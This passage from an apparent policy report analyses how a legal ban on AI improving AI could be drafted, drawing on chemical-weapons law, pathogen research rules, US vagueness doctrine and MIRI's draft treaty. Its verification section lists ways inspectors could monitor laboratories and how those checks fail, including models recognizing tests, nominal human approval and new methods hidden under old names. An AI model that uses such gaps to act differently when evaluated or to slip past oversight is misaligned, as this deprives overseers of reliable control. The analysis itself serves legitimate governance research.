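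The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and they were still not in the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was still a prohibited weapon, because it was a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add several families of Novichok-type agents to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020. Using the agents as weapons was already illegal, but listing them added duties to declare them, inspections and tight limits on production.

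The updated list was incomplete within weeks. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The gap affected only routine inspection, because the treaty's ban also covers unscheduled chemicals used as weapons. If it had covered only scheduled chemicals, the treaty's members would have had to argue about whether the new molecule was close enough to a listed one.

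A definition by purpose can also cover too much. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover, who got a minor burn on her thumb. Her conduct fit the wording of the definition because the chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the law to reach ordinary local crimes.

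Purpose would be a poor test for AI improving AI, because the engineer in (A) and the laboratory running the team of agents in (F) both want a better model. The treaty works because hardly anyone else needs a nerve agent for the reason an army does. An AI ban would have to test for a more specific aim, such as building a system that can design its successor, but laboratories could often say truthfully that they were only trying to write better software.

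The rule on types and quantities is easier to transfer to AI. If a laboratory declares that a project is tuning a learning rate, a regulator can ask why it needs 10,000 chips for a month, or why the tuning program has permission to rewrite the training code. Such questions don't prove the laboratory's intent, but they make a false description harder to maintain.

The separation between the ban and the schedules may be even more useful. A law could define prohibited conduct functionally and keep a separate list of practices that laboratories must declare, such as long agent runs on large clusters. If the list missed a new technique, inspectors might overlook it for a while, but the technique wouldn't become legal. The list could also include lawful activities, since being listed would lead to inspection, not punishment.

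### Rules for research on dangerous pathogens

American policy on pathogen research is closer to an AI ban because it regulates experiments by what they might produce. In 2011 the public learned that two research groups had enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, the US government issued a policy for federally funded research on 15 agents, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. Officials had to review work on these agents if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The research counted as "of concern" only if its results could also be directly misused to do serious harm.

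The list of agents made it easy to rule out most laboratories, but it left obvious gaps. It omitted the coronavirus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, so the policy would not have covered an experiment to make that virus more transmissible. Other federal rules partly filled this gap. In May 2024 the government published a replacement policy with much broader definitions, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the new policy.

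| Rule | Agents | Experiments | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | 7 kinds | Results could be directly misused to do serious harm |
| Policy of 2024, Category 1 | Several official lists of dangerous agents | 9 kinds of outcome | Much the same |
| Policy of 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that the work might turn into one | 4 kinds of outcome | The result may pose a significant threat |
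| Executive order of 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | 7 kinds of outcome | "Significant societal consequences" could follow |

The seven outcomes in the order are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but the order drops that policy's list of 15 agents. It covers work that would "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes, so it can apply to a failed attempt as well as an accidental success. For example, a microbiologist might breed drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to find out how resistance arises. The 2012 policy didn't apply to this experiment because tuberculosis wasn't on its list. Under the order, the experiment confers resistance on a dangerous agent, so coverage depends on whether it could have "significant societal consequences", a phrase the order doesn't define.

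The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Meanwhile, researchers had to check their own projects against the order's short definition, and many complained that they couldn't tell which experiments the government meant. In July, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis.

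EU lawmakers responded to an unclear term in the mutagenesis exemption by adding numerical criteria. Here the government did the opposite. It broadened the definition to fix a narrow list, then removed the list before anyone had written the guidance meant to replace it. The breadth of the 2024 policy might have been workable because institutions had a year to prepare, but the order applied almost immediately.

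A virologist often can't be sure that a mutation will increase transmission until the experiment is over, so the 2024 policy relies on what researchers can "reasonably" anticipate. A gain test for AI would have to do the same. But pathogen rules can also rely on the identity of the organism, which a laboratory can establish by sequencing it. AI engineers have no comparable list of dangerous starting models to help them identify which training experiments to worry about.

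AI research does leave better records. A code repository can show every change an agent made, and logs show which runs used which chips, so an investigator could reconstruct what happened in (E) more completely than most laboratory experiments. The records are less helpful for establishing what anyone expected or wanted to happen, which a court must decide to apply "seek" and "reasonably anticipated".

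### Fair notice and prison terms

An institution that breaks the order's rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Vague wording has worse consequences if the penalty is prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it arbitrarily. A law doesn't have to answer every borderline case to survive, but it must give people a fair chance to avoid committing the crime.

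In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed a minimum sentence of 15 years on certain repeat offenders. That part counted earlier crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how somebody ordinarily commits the crime, estimate the risk of that imaginary case and decide whether it was serious enough. The Court found this too uncertain, but it did not object in general to laws that depend on the risk of what a defendant actually did. An AI law would be vulnerable to a similar challenge if it punished the use of methods that "ordinarily" carry a serious risk of rapid self-improvement. It would be safer if it depended on what a particular agent did, with which permissions and to which model.

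Eight days earlier, the Court had decided *McFadden v. United States*, a case about the federal law on legal highs. The law, passed in 1986, treats a drug meant for human consumption as illegal if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and either its effect is also substantially similar or stronger, or the seller claims or intends such an effect. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", stimulants of this kind. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the similarity, and that the law would otherwise be too vague.

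The Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge in either of two ways. They could show that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even if he didn't know what it was. Or they could show that he knew which substance he had and the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know it was illegal. The Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had not fully explained this requirement. It left the "substantially similar" test in place and observed that requiring knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness.

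The reasoning is only partly reassuring, because a knowledge requirement does much less for people who knew the facts but misjudged the legal boundary than for people who were mistaken about the facts. A chemist may know the exact structure of two molecules and still not know whether a jury will find them substantially similar. Similarly, an engineer can know every change an agent made and be unable to say whether it acted with "material autonomy", the phrase in ControlAI's UK draft.

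Still, a knowledge requirement would work better with some AI tests than with others. The engineer in (E) knows that the agent can rewrite the learning algorithm, because somebody had to give it access to the file. The supervisor in (F) knows how often people review the work. Under a gain test, a prosecutor would have to show that the researcher expected the gain or recklessly ignored the chance of it, so the most surprising breakthroughs would be the hardest to punish.

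British law allows a weaker standard. Somebody who supplies a psychoactive substance can be guilty if they "ought to know or suspect" what it is, and can face up to seven years in prison. That standard may be tolerable for a dealer selling unlabeled powder, but it would be harsh on a junior engineer who ran an approved script without realizing how much the agent could change, particularly with the 20-year maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill or the life sentence in ControlAI's draft. American courts can strike down a statute for vagueness, but British courts can't do this to an Act of Parliament. They can interpret the Act narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights law, and such a declaration leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it.

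A law can give people notice by warning them before punishing them. Under the Psychoactive Substances Act, police and local councils can send a notice telling somebody to stop, and a court can then issue an order that is a crime to disobey. Police reported only nine notices to the Home Office, and courts issued no orders. The Home Office suggests that most shops had already stopped selling the drugs, or that police found arrests more effective. AI laboratories are fewer than drug dealers and much easier to find, so warnings should suit them better. An engineer who continued after a warning could hardly claim not to have known what the law prohibited. But AI agents could go on making changes while lawyers argued about the notice, so the law would also need a power to suspend a run.

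## Leaving the boundary to a regulator

A legislature that can't foresee which techniques will matter can delegate to a regulator the power to decide what the ban covers. The law states a purpose and a broad category of conduct, and the regulator decides which activities belong in the category, revising its decisions as practice changes. If engineers invented a harmless technique, the regulator could permit it within weeks without a change to the statute.

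The US Congress did something similar for nuclear research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but let a commission release whatever it judged safe. The Department of Energy now has that task and keeps a running record of what officials have released. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research.

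### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest attempt to apply this method to AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. The treaty is broader than a ban on AI improving AI, because it also restricts research by people, but drafting it posed the same problem of how to outlaw dangerous improvements that nobody can list in advance.

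Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed to get there
- methods of spreading training over many sites that would let somebody build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that evade the treaty's limits on training
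- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first category is a test based on gain, but it sets no numerical threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later MIRI paper, shortens the whole rule to a ban on research that would undermine the limits on training, and gives research on general-purpose capabilities and distributed training as examples.

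An expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, fills in the rest. Its Research Controls division classifies each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research may continue, but it is monitored and open to review. Countries may not conduct or allow banned research, or assist it by funding, teaching or publishing. The division also answers researchers' questions about the boundaries. It can change those boundaries, including the definition of restricted research, without a treaty amendment, so a project that is legal one month could be banned the next.

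Each of the two leading governments can veto the agency's decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general can move the research boundary immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that fundamental changes would need a formal amendment and that the countries would hold a review conference every three years.

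AI for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, stays legal if the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That condition matters more than the examples. Article VIII also mentions "scientific discovery" as an application, and AI research is a science, so a laboratory could try to describe the team of agents in (F) as an application. Only the condition would exclude the agents, because they improve a general-purpose model.

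For training, the draft uses a list of permitted techniques. It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist" that the agency maintains. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, as is further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. By the draft's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for a training run.

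The whitelist also helps to enforce Article VIII, because an inspector who finds an unlisted method in a large run has evidence that somebody did restricted research. The European Commission would have been able to update the AI Act's abandoned Annex I, but that list determined what the law covered, whereas MIRI's determines what laboratories may do.

### How the draft changed

The November 2025 text revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier draft describes itself as an illustration and acknowledges a lack of expertise in international law. The two versions differ most in how much they leave to the regulator.

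| | Book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they improve capability or efficiency at all | Restricted if the improvement is significant or dramatic |
| AI paradigms other than machine learning | All research restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Research on specific applications | No exemption in Article VIII | Permitted and encouraged |
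| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, with no whitelist | Approval, using only whitelisted methods |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote in a council of 15 | Consensus of the council, initially two countries |

The website version of *Article VIII* is so broad that an engineer could safely assume it restricted any better way to train a frontier model. Under the later, narrower version, an engineer has to know how large an improvement is "significant", and only the agency can say. The revision therefore spares more harmless research and gives the regulator more power.

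The procedures changed too. Under the website's *Article IV*, a laboratory may start a medium-sized run if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. The council can also exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits by a two-thirds vote. Under *Article III*, six of the council's 15 members could confirm an emergency change if only the required ten attended and all ten voted. In the later version, as MIRI summarizes it, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each monitored run.

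### What a tuning run would need

Both the later draft and the website's *Article II* define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Nearly every search updates parameters, because each trial trains a model. Neither version defines "large-scale" or specifies whether to add up the trials. The sensible reading is that the whole search counts as one run, since otherwise a laboratory could divide a huge project into thousands of small ones.

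The overnight run in (A) is probably too small to matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. In 12 hours they would get through about 7% of that. An engineer would need around 230 such chips to reach the monitoring threshold overnight. For larger searches, the requirements grow with the total:

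| Operations in the whole search | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | A report in advance, approval, monitoring, and a whitelist entry for every method |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The same for a new model; illegal for a model that has already gone through its main training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal without a special authorization |

A whitelist entry for "Bayesian search over learning rate and batch size" would cover a larger version of (A). An entry for "hyperparameter tuning" would raise the earlier problem that a hyperparameter can be a file of code. Under a regulator, however, the laboratory must submit its training code before it starts, so an official can see what the search can vary. The agency can also reword an entry that laboratories have begun to interpret too broadly.

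Article VIII applies at any size, so even small tuning runs must pass that test. A better learning rate would hardly ever raise capability "significantly". Under the website's wording, however, the search for one could count as restricted research, because a better learning rate makes training a frontier model more efficient. The engineer would then depend on the agency to classify tuning as controlled rather than banned.

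The agent in (E) shows why the draft needs both parts. Ten hours on one H100 is less than half a percent of the monitoring threshold, so the training limits don't apply to the agent's work. Article VIII applies if the new learning algorithm turns out to be a major advance, but perhaps nobody will know that until the agent has found it. The whitelist is then a second barrier, because no laboratory may use the algorithm in a run above 10²² FLOP until the agency lists it.

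### A committee that decides what counts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's idea of forbidding searches over "algorithmically rich" spaces came from an online discussion of this draft. Benson-Tilsen had first asked whether the research restrictions basically meant that a committee decides what counts as research toward artificial general intelligence and that research is then banned. The drafter who admitted to not yet having good answers also said that the details of Article VIII would probably be their next big project for a couple of months. MIRI's list of publications, which runs to September 2026, contains no paper that settles the question.

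Some of Benson-Tilsen's other suggestions would give such a committee criteria to apply. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. Or the committee could ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This test is practical, but ordinary tuning software would fail it, since Bayesian search works about as well on a weather model as on a language model.

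Benson-Tilsen also worried that the committee itself could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary and would face strong pressure to restrict less. The concern is reasonable, because laboratories know more about their methods than officials do and can point to every harmless technique the rules delay, while the danger from permitting a technique is usually speculative. In MIRI's draft, lobbyists would concentrate on two governments that both want a strong AI industry. The vetoes would help only if at least one of those governments resisted the lobbying.

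Waiting for a legislature does harm too, because errors can stay in the law for years. The EU will have taken almost ten years to fix its rules on gene-edited plants. As a rough illustration, suppose that changes in practice leave ten more techniques wrongly classified each year. If a legislature takes five years to correct each error, about 50 are in force at any time. If a regulator takes six months, about five are. If pressure also leads the regulator to permit four dangerous techniques a year, and each permission lasts five years, that adds 20 errors, for a total of about 25.

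The regulator still makes half as many errors as the legislature, but most of them now involve permitting dangerous techniques, and laboratories will have pushed hardest for the techniques that help them most. The lower total won't reassure anyone who thinks one such error could be catastrophic.

A drafter can reduce this risk by making it harder to loosen the rules than to tighten them. For example, the regulator could restrict a technique immediately but would have to publish its reasons and wait 90 days before permitting one, so that legislators could object. MIRI's emergency power favors tightening because it applies only when inaction is risky. However, either government can end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval for 30 days.

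### Rulings, expiry dates and size limits

An engineer who is unsure whether a project is allowed needs an answer before starting it. A regulator can give one through an advance ruling, which is a formal decision on a plan described to it. The US tax authority issues such rulings on planned transactions. They protect the taxpayer who asked, provided the description was accurate, but other taxpayers can't rely on them.

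MIRI's research division would answer researchers' questions, which is close to an advance ruling, but Article VIII doesn't make the answers binding or set a deadline for them. A criminal ban should do both. If the regulator has told an engineer that a search is legal, a prosecutor shouldn't be able to argue the opposite a year later. The protection has to be limited to the work described to the regulator, which is a problem for agents because they may try things that nobody described. A ruling for (E) would have to specify which files the agent may change and stop protecting the laboratory if the agent changed others.

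Making exemptions expire addresses another weakness of lists, which is that they tend to gain entries and never lose any. If each exemption lasts two years, the laboratories that benefit must justify it again, and the regulator can regularly check whether the name still describes the same practice. American copyright law, which bans breaking digital locks, works this way. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time, with a short procedure for uncontested renewals. An exemption for tuning would presumably be renewed easily under such a procedure.

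The workload can be heavy, though. A whitelist of 200 techniques with two-year permissions means about two renewals a week. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator is late in deciding on a renewal. EU rules on hazardous substances in electronics set expiry dates for exemptions, but an exemption stays valid while the Commission considers a request to renew it. Some exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later. Automatic expiry would have been worse for manufacturers, who would have had to stop selling a legal product because of the regulator's backlog. For AI, a drafter could let permissions for low-risk techniques such as tuning continue during a delay and let the rest lapse.

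Adding a size limit to a permission reduces the damage if the permission turns out to be too broad. "Architecture search, up to 10²² operations" is safer than "architecture search" alone, and an inspector can check the number. But such limits go out of date. JOLT Digest (2026) warns that more efficient training could make FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run at the monitoring threshold would reach a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training altogether.

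This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as training. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator that reviewed its size limits every three years could be far behind after a single discovery.

### Legal limits on delegation

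A US regulator has only the authority that Congress gives it. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license AI models in general or classify AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance, which surely include restricting AI research. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the regulation of power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

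*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. If Congress banned "automated AI research" without defining the phrase, a regulator could announce that tuning was exempt, but a court could disagree.

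The Court accepted, however, that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. A drafter should therefore write "automated AI research, as the agency defines it by rule", and list the factors the agency must consider. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is usually easy to do, even in criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Like MIRI's emergency changes, those bans expire unless officials take further steps.

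Speed is a bigger practical obstacle. According to Mark and Scher, an important federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another review of up to 90 days. These steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. The agency needs a separate approval to send laboratories a standard questionnaire, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts interpret the exception narrowly. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. This would make the regulator faster, but it would also remove some of the public scrutiny that could expose a bad decision.

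A treaty body may also be unable to change the rules for American laboratories on its own. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not law that American courts could enforce. If that reasoning applied to MIRI's agreement, a change to the whitelist would bind American laboratories only after a domestic agency had adopted it. The draft's ban on publishing and teaching certain research is also vulnerable under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume such a restriction unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts have been more willing to uphold rules about what software does, so a ban on running a research agent should be easier to defend than a ban on describing one.

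The EU has a formal system for keeping lists current. A law can let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and either the Parliament or the Council may object to an act or withdraw the power. The AI Act uses this method for its compute threshold, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission can change that number, and the Parliament and Council normally have three months to object, extendable by another three.

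Whether a new tuning method belongs on a list is probably a non-essential detail that the legislature could leave to a regulator. But the legislature would have to decide for itself whether AI agents may do AI research at all, because that is a political choice. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on guarding sea borders because the decision settled political questions and affected individuals' rights. An EU law therefore could not give a regulator as much power to redefine restricted research as MIRI's Article VIII gives the agency.

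### What inspectors can check

A regulator's list is of little use if nobody can tell whether laboratories follow it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms that could help, from whistleblower rewards and search warrants to automated reviews of training code. Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, so the paper doesn't compare ways of drafting a ban. But the mechanisms suit some clauses much better than others.

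| What the clause depends on | What an inspector looks for | Most useful mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted techniques | A method that isn't on the list | Review of training code | A new method under an old name |
| Autonomy | Whether a person really made the decisions | Records and resident auditors | Nominal approval also leaves good records |
| Openness of the search | Whether the system can write new algorithms | Automated review of all code | Programs disguised as settings |
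| Gain | A jump in capability that nobody can explain | Tests of the finished model | The gain has already happened |

The list is easiest to check on chips that inspectors already monitor. Software can compare the training code with the approved methods and report only what doesn't match, without showing a company's secrets to a foreign official. Scher considers this review especially valuable because anyone who secretly finds a better algorithm will want to use it on the largest clusters, which are the most likely to be monitored. A search test is almost as easy to check, because the same software could flag a program that writes and runs new training algorithms.

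Gains in a model's abilities are harder to regulate. Scher notes that researchers can't reliably predict how changes in training will affect those abilities, and that models increasingly recognize tests, so a surprising score can justify an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Asking laboratories to register their research plans in advance is also difficult because the effects of research are hard to foresee. But registration would prevent some accidental violations and make it harder for a laboratory to claim that unregistered work was a misunderstanding.

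Inspectors could require software that reads what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce, and flags AI research. This mechanism suits a ban on AI improving AI particularly well. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses, such as help with biological weapons. Adding AI research would be fairly simple, in Scher's view, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers every relevant chip would be very difficult. The software would also need a definition to apply. It could probably recognize an agent rewriting a learning algorithm, but the text of a session might not show whether an engineer would later read every line, as in (D).

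All of this works only where inspectors know about the chips. According to earlier work that Scher cites, about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. For hidden projects Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and a whistleblower has to recognize a violation before reporting it. An employee can easily see that a method isn't on a published list, but needs much more confidence to report a colleague because an experiment might "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence.

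## Three model clauses tested on techniques from 2017 to 2026

A published list helps a whistleblower only while it describes what laboratories do, and a functional test can also become outdated. We can compare how well each approach holds up over time by applying model clauses to techniques from different years. The three clauses below are illustrations written for this report. No legislature or campaign group has proposed them, and a real statute would need many more definitions.

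In all three clauses, improving an AI system means making it more capable, or cheaper to train or run. A search program that learns from its earlier trials counts as an AI system, but the fixed algorithm that trains a model doesn't, so ordinary training stays legal.

The closed list is the simplest:

> No person may use an AI system to improve an AI system, except by hyperparameter tuning or neural architecture search.

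The joint test combines conditions on autonomy, search and gain:

> No person may use an AI system to improve AI systems if the system
> - decides what to try or keep without a person examining each decision,
> - can write new algorithms, and
> - is likely, over six months, to cut by more than 10% the computing power that the developer needs to match its best general-purpose model.

The renewable clause starts from a wider ban and adds temporary exemptions:

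> No person may use an AI system to improve AI systems if the system meets any of those three conditions, unless an exemption applies. Until January 1, 2029, the exemptions are searches of up to 5,000 chip-hours that choose only among options people listed beforehand, and code that a person reads in full before anyone uses it. The regulator may renew an exemption for two years, add one after 90 days' notice, or narrow or suspend one immediately.

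### What "and" and "or" do

Each condition picks out a set of projects. If A, S and G are the projects that meet the autonomy, search and gain conditions, "and" bans only the projects in all three sets, while "or" bans every project in at least one:

$$A \cap S \cap G \;\subseteq\; A \;\subseteq\; A \cup S \cup G$$

If each of the three conditions applied to half of all projects, independently of the others, joining them with "and" would ban one project in eight, and joining them with "or" would ban seven in eight. Real conditions overlap more, since the agents that can write code are often the ones that laboratories leave to work alone. Even so, an extra condition can't widen a ban if it is joined with "and", or narrow it if it is joined with "or". A ban that uses "and" is also easier to escape, because a laboratory has to avoid only one condition, and may be able to do so with nominal approval.

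*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes two language-model agents that completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days to design software that detects collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose among six networks for processing video frames, five for combining the frames over time, and a few options for most other settings. This gave 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

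Nobody examined each choice, so the project meets the autonomy condition. But the designs came from a list of options, and a better collision detector doesn't make a general-purpose model cheaper to train. The project is therefore legal under the joint test, but would be illegal if we changed the test's "and" to "or".

The renewable clause uses "or", but its exemption for searches among listed options would cover most of the project, which used 3,227 chip-hours of training. However, the system also repaired itself 64 times by having a language model propose a change to the code after an experiment crashed. A strict regulator could say that these repairs went beyond the listed options.

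### The six activities under each clause

| Activity | Closed list | Joint test | Renewable clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Bayesian search | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| (B) Architecture search | Legal | Legal | Legal up to 5,000 chip-hours |
| (C) Model-written training data | Illegal | Contested: the model writes exercises, not algorithms, but its successor may learn new procedures from them. | Illegal until the regulator exempts it |
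| (D) Coding assistant | Illegal | Legal | Contested: the assistant has probably run the code before the engineer reads it. |
| (E) Agent rewriting algorithms | Contested: the agent writes new algorithms, but researchers have already classed such an agent as a tuning method. | Contested: a speedup on a small training program may do nothing for the developer's best model. | Illegal |
| (F) Team of agents | Contested: the list doesn't name agents, but a laboratory could report each experiment as tuning or architecture search. | Illegal | Illegal |

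The closed list performs worst. It forbids the coding assistant, which is harmless and extremely common, yet it could be argued to permit both kinds of agent. The joint test permits all the routine work but may also permit (E), because nobody can say in advance whether a new learning algorithm will matter for a large model.

A drafter could try to catch (E) by applying the ban when any two of the three conditions are met. The agent meets the autonomy and search conditions, so its developer could no longer rely on doubts about the gain. But (B) would also be illegal whenever its search was likely to find a sufficiently efficient design, even though its menu of blocks hadn't changed.

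The renewable clause bans both (E) and (F) without any need to argue about gain. But it also blocks (C) until the regulator acts, even though laboratories have trained models on AI-written material for years.

### Moving the drafting date

The closed list above has two entries that look natural today. A careful drafter would have chosen differently in other years:

| Drafted in | Likely exemptions | Wrongly forbidden later | Wrongly allowed later |
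|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Grid search and random search | Bayesian search and architecture search | Very little |
| Mid-2022 | Hyperparameter tuning and architecture search | Training on AI feedback, and reviewed coding assistance | Agents that rewrite training code as "tuning" |
| Mid-2026 | Tuning and architecture search within set options, AI feedback, model-written data and reviewed code | Automatic repair of crashed experiments, for a start | Agents that run much of a training project as "data generation" |

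In 2017, a drafter would probably have consulted *Deep Learning*, a textbook published the year before. Its chapter *Practical methodology* says that grid search is common practice for three or fewer hyperparameters, and that random search, which tries settings at random, is more convenient and finds good values faster. But it does not "unambiguously recommend" Bayesian search, which sometimes did better than human experts and sometimes failed catastrophically.

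A list based on that advice would have exempted the wrong methods. Grid search and random search don't learn from earlier trials, so under the definitions above they need no exemption. The Bayesian search in (A) does need one, and by 2022 it had become the most common method after manual tuning among the practitioners surveyed in *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022).

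Architecture search would also have been easy to leave out. According to the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, researchers had worked on it since at least the late 1980s, but it attracted little attention until Zoph and Le's paper. Only two years after our imaginary law, the foreword to *Automated Machine Learning* (Hutter, Kotthoff and Vanschoren, 2019) counted it among the field's "bread-and-butter techniques".

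The drafter could have avoided these omissions by exempting "automated machine learning" as a whole, but that would have exempted too much. *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) defined the term as an attempt to replace people in choosing a system's configuration, meaning everything that affects performance except the parameters set during training. That includes the learning algorithm, so the definition would arguably exempt the agent in (E). It would help less with (C), because the paper left data collection to people.

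### What a list from 2022 would have missed

By mid-2022 a drafter had much better material. *Hyperparameter optimization* (Bischl, 2023) reviews grid and random search, evolution strategies, Bayesian optimization and methods such as Hyperband, which briefly tries many settings and continues only with the promising ones. With so many accepted methods, exempting "hyperparameter tuning" by its general name would have seemed sensible, and also safe, since people normally stay in charge. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* advises engineers to improve a configuration step by step, because an algorithm can't practically search every possible configuration.

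Architecture search was harder to define. Researchers usually described it in three parts: a set of possible designs, a strategy for searching that set and a way to estimate how well each design performs. But that description doesn't fit the popular "one-shot" methods, which combine searching and estimating by training one large network that contains many candidate designs. A drafter who copied the three parts into the law would have left it unclear whether the law covered these methods, a large and harmless branch of the field. The boundary with tuning was also unclear, since the 2023 survey notes that some researchers treat architecture search as a subset of hyperparameter optimization.

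The list's first serious failure would have come within months. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) described how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. People wrote roughly ten principles instead of making the tens of thousands of judgments that the usual method needed. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one, judged by a principle. Those choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

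A closed list of permitted techniques written in mid-2022 would have made Constitutional AI illegal, because the method wasn't published until that December. A defense lawyer could argue that a less harmful model isn't a more capable one. But the method also made training cheaper, because researchers no longer had to collect new human labels whenever they changed the objective. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also describes the method as "self-improvement", and a prosecutor would have quoted that as evidence.

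Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm, so a safety law would have blocked a useful safety technique. But Bai and colleagues warn that automated supervision could make decisions harder to see.

Training on AI feedback soon became ordinary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites *Constitutional AI* along with later work on AI feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and classified 340 as work on models that train on data or rewards they generate themselves. It calls improvement against a fixed, external standard "already industrial practice".

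A 2022 list would also have forbidden most of the coding assistance that followed, including Claude's work on most of Anthropic's new code. Some of that work is as harmless as (D), but the list would have had no entry for any of it.

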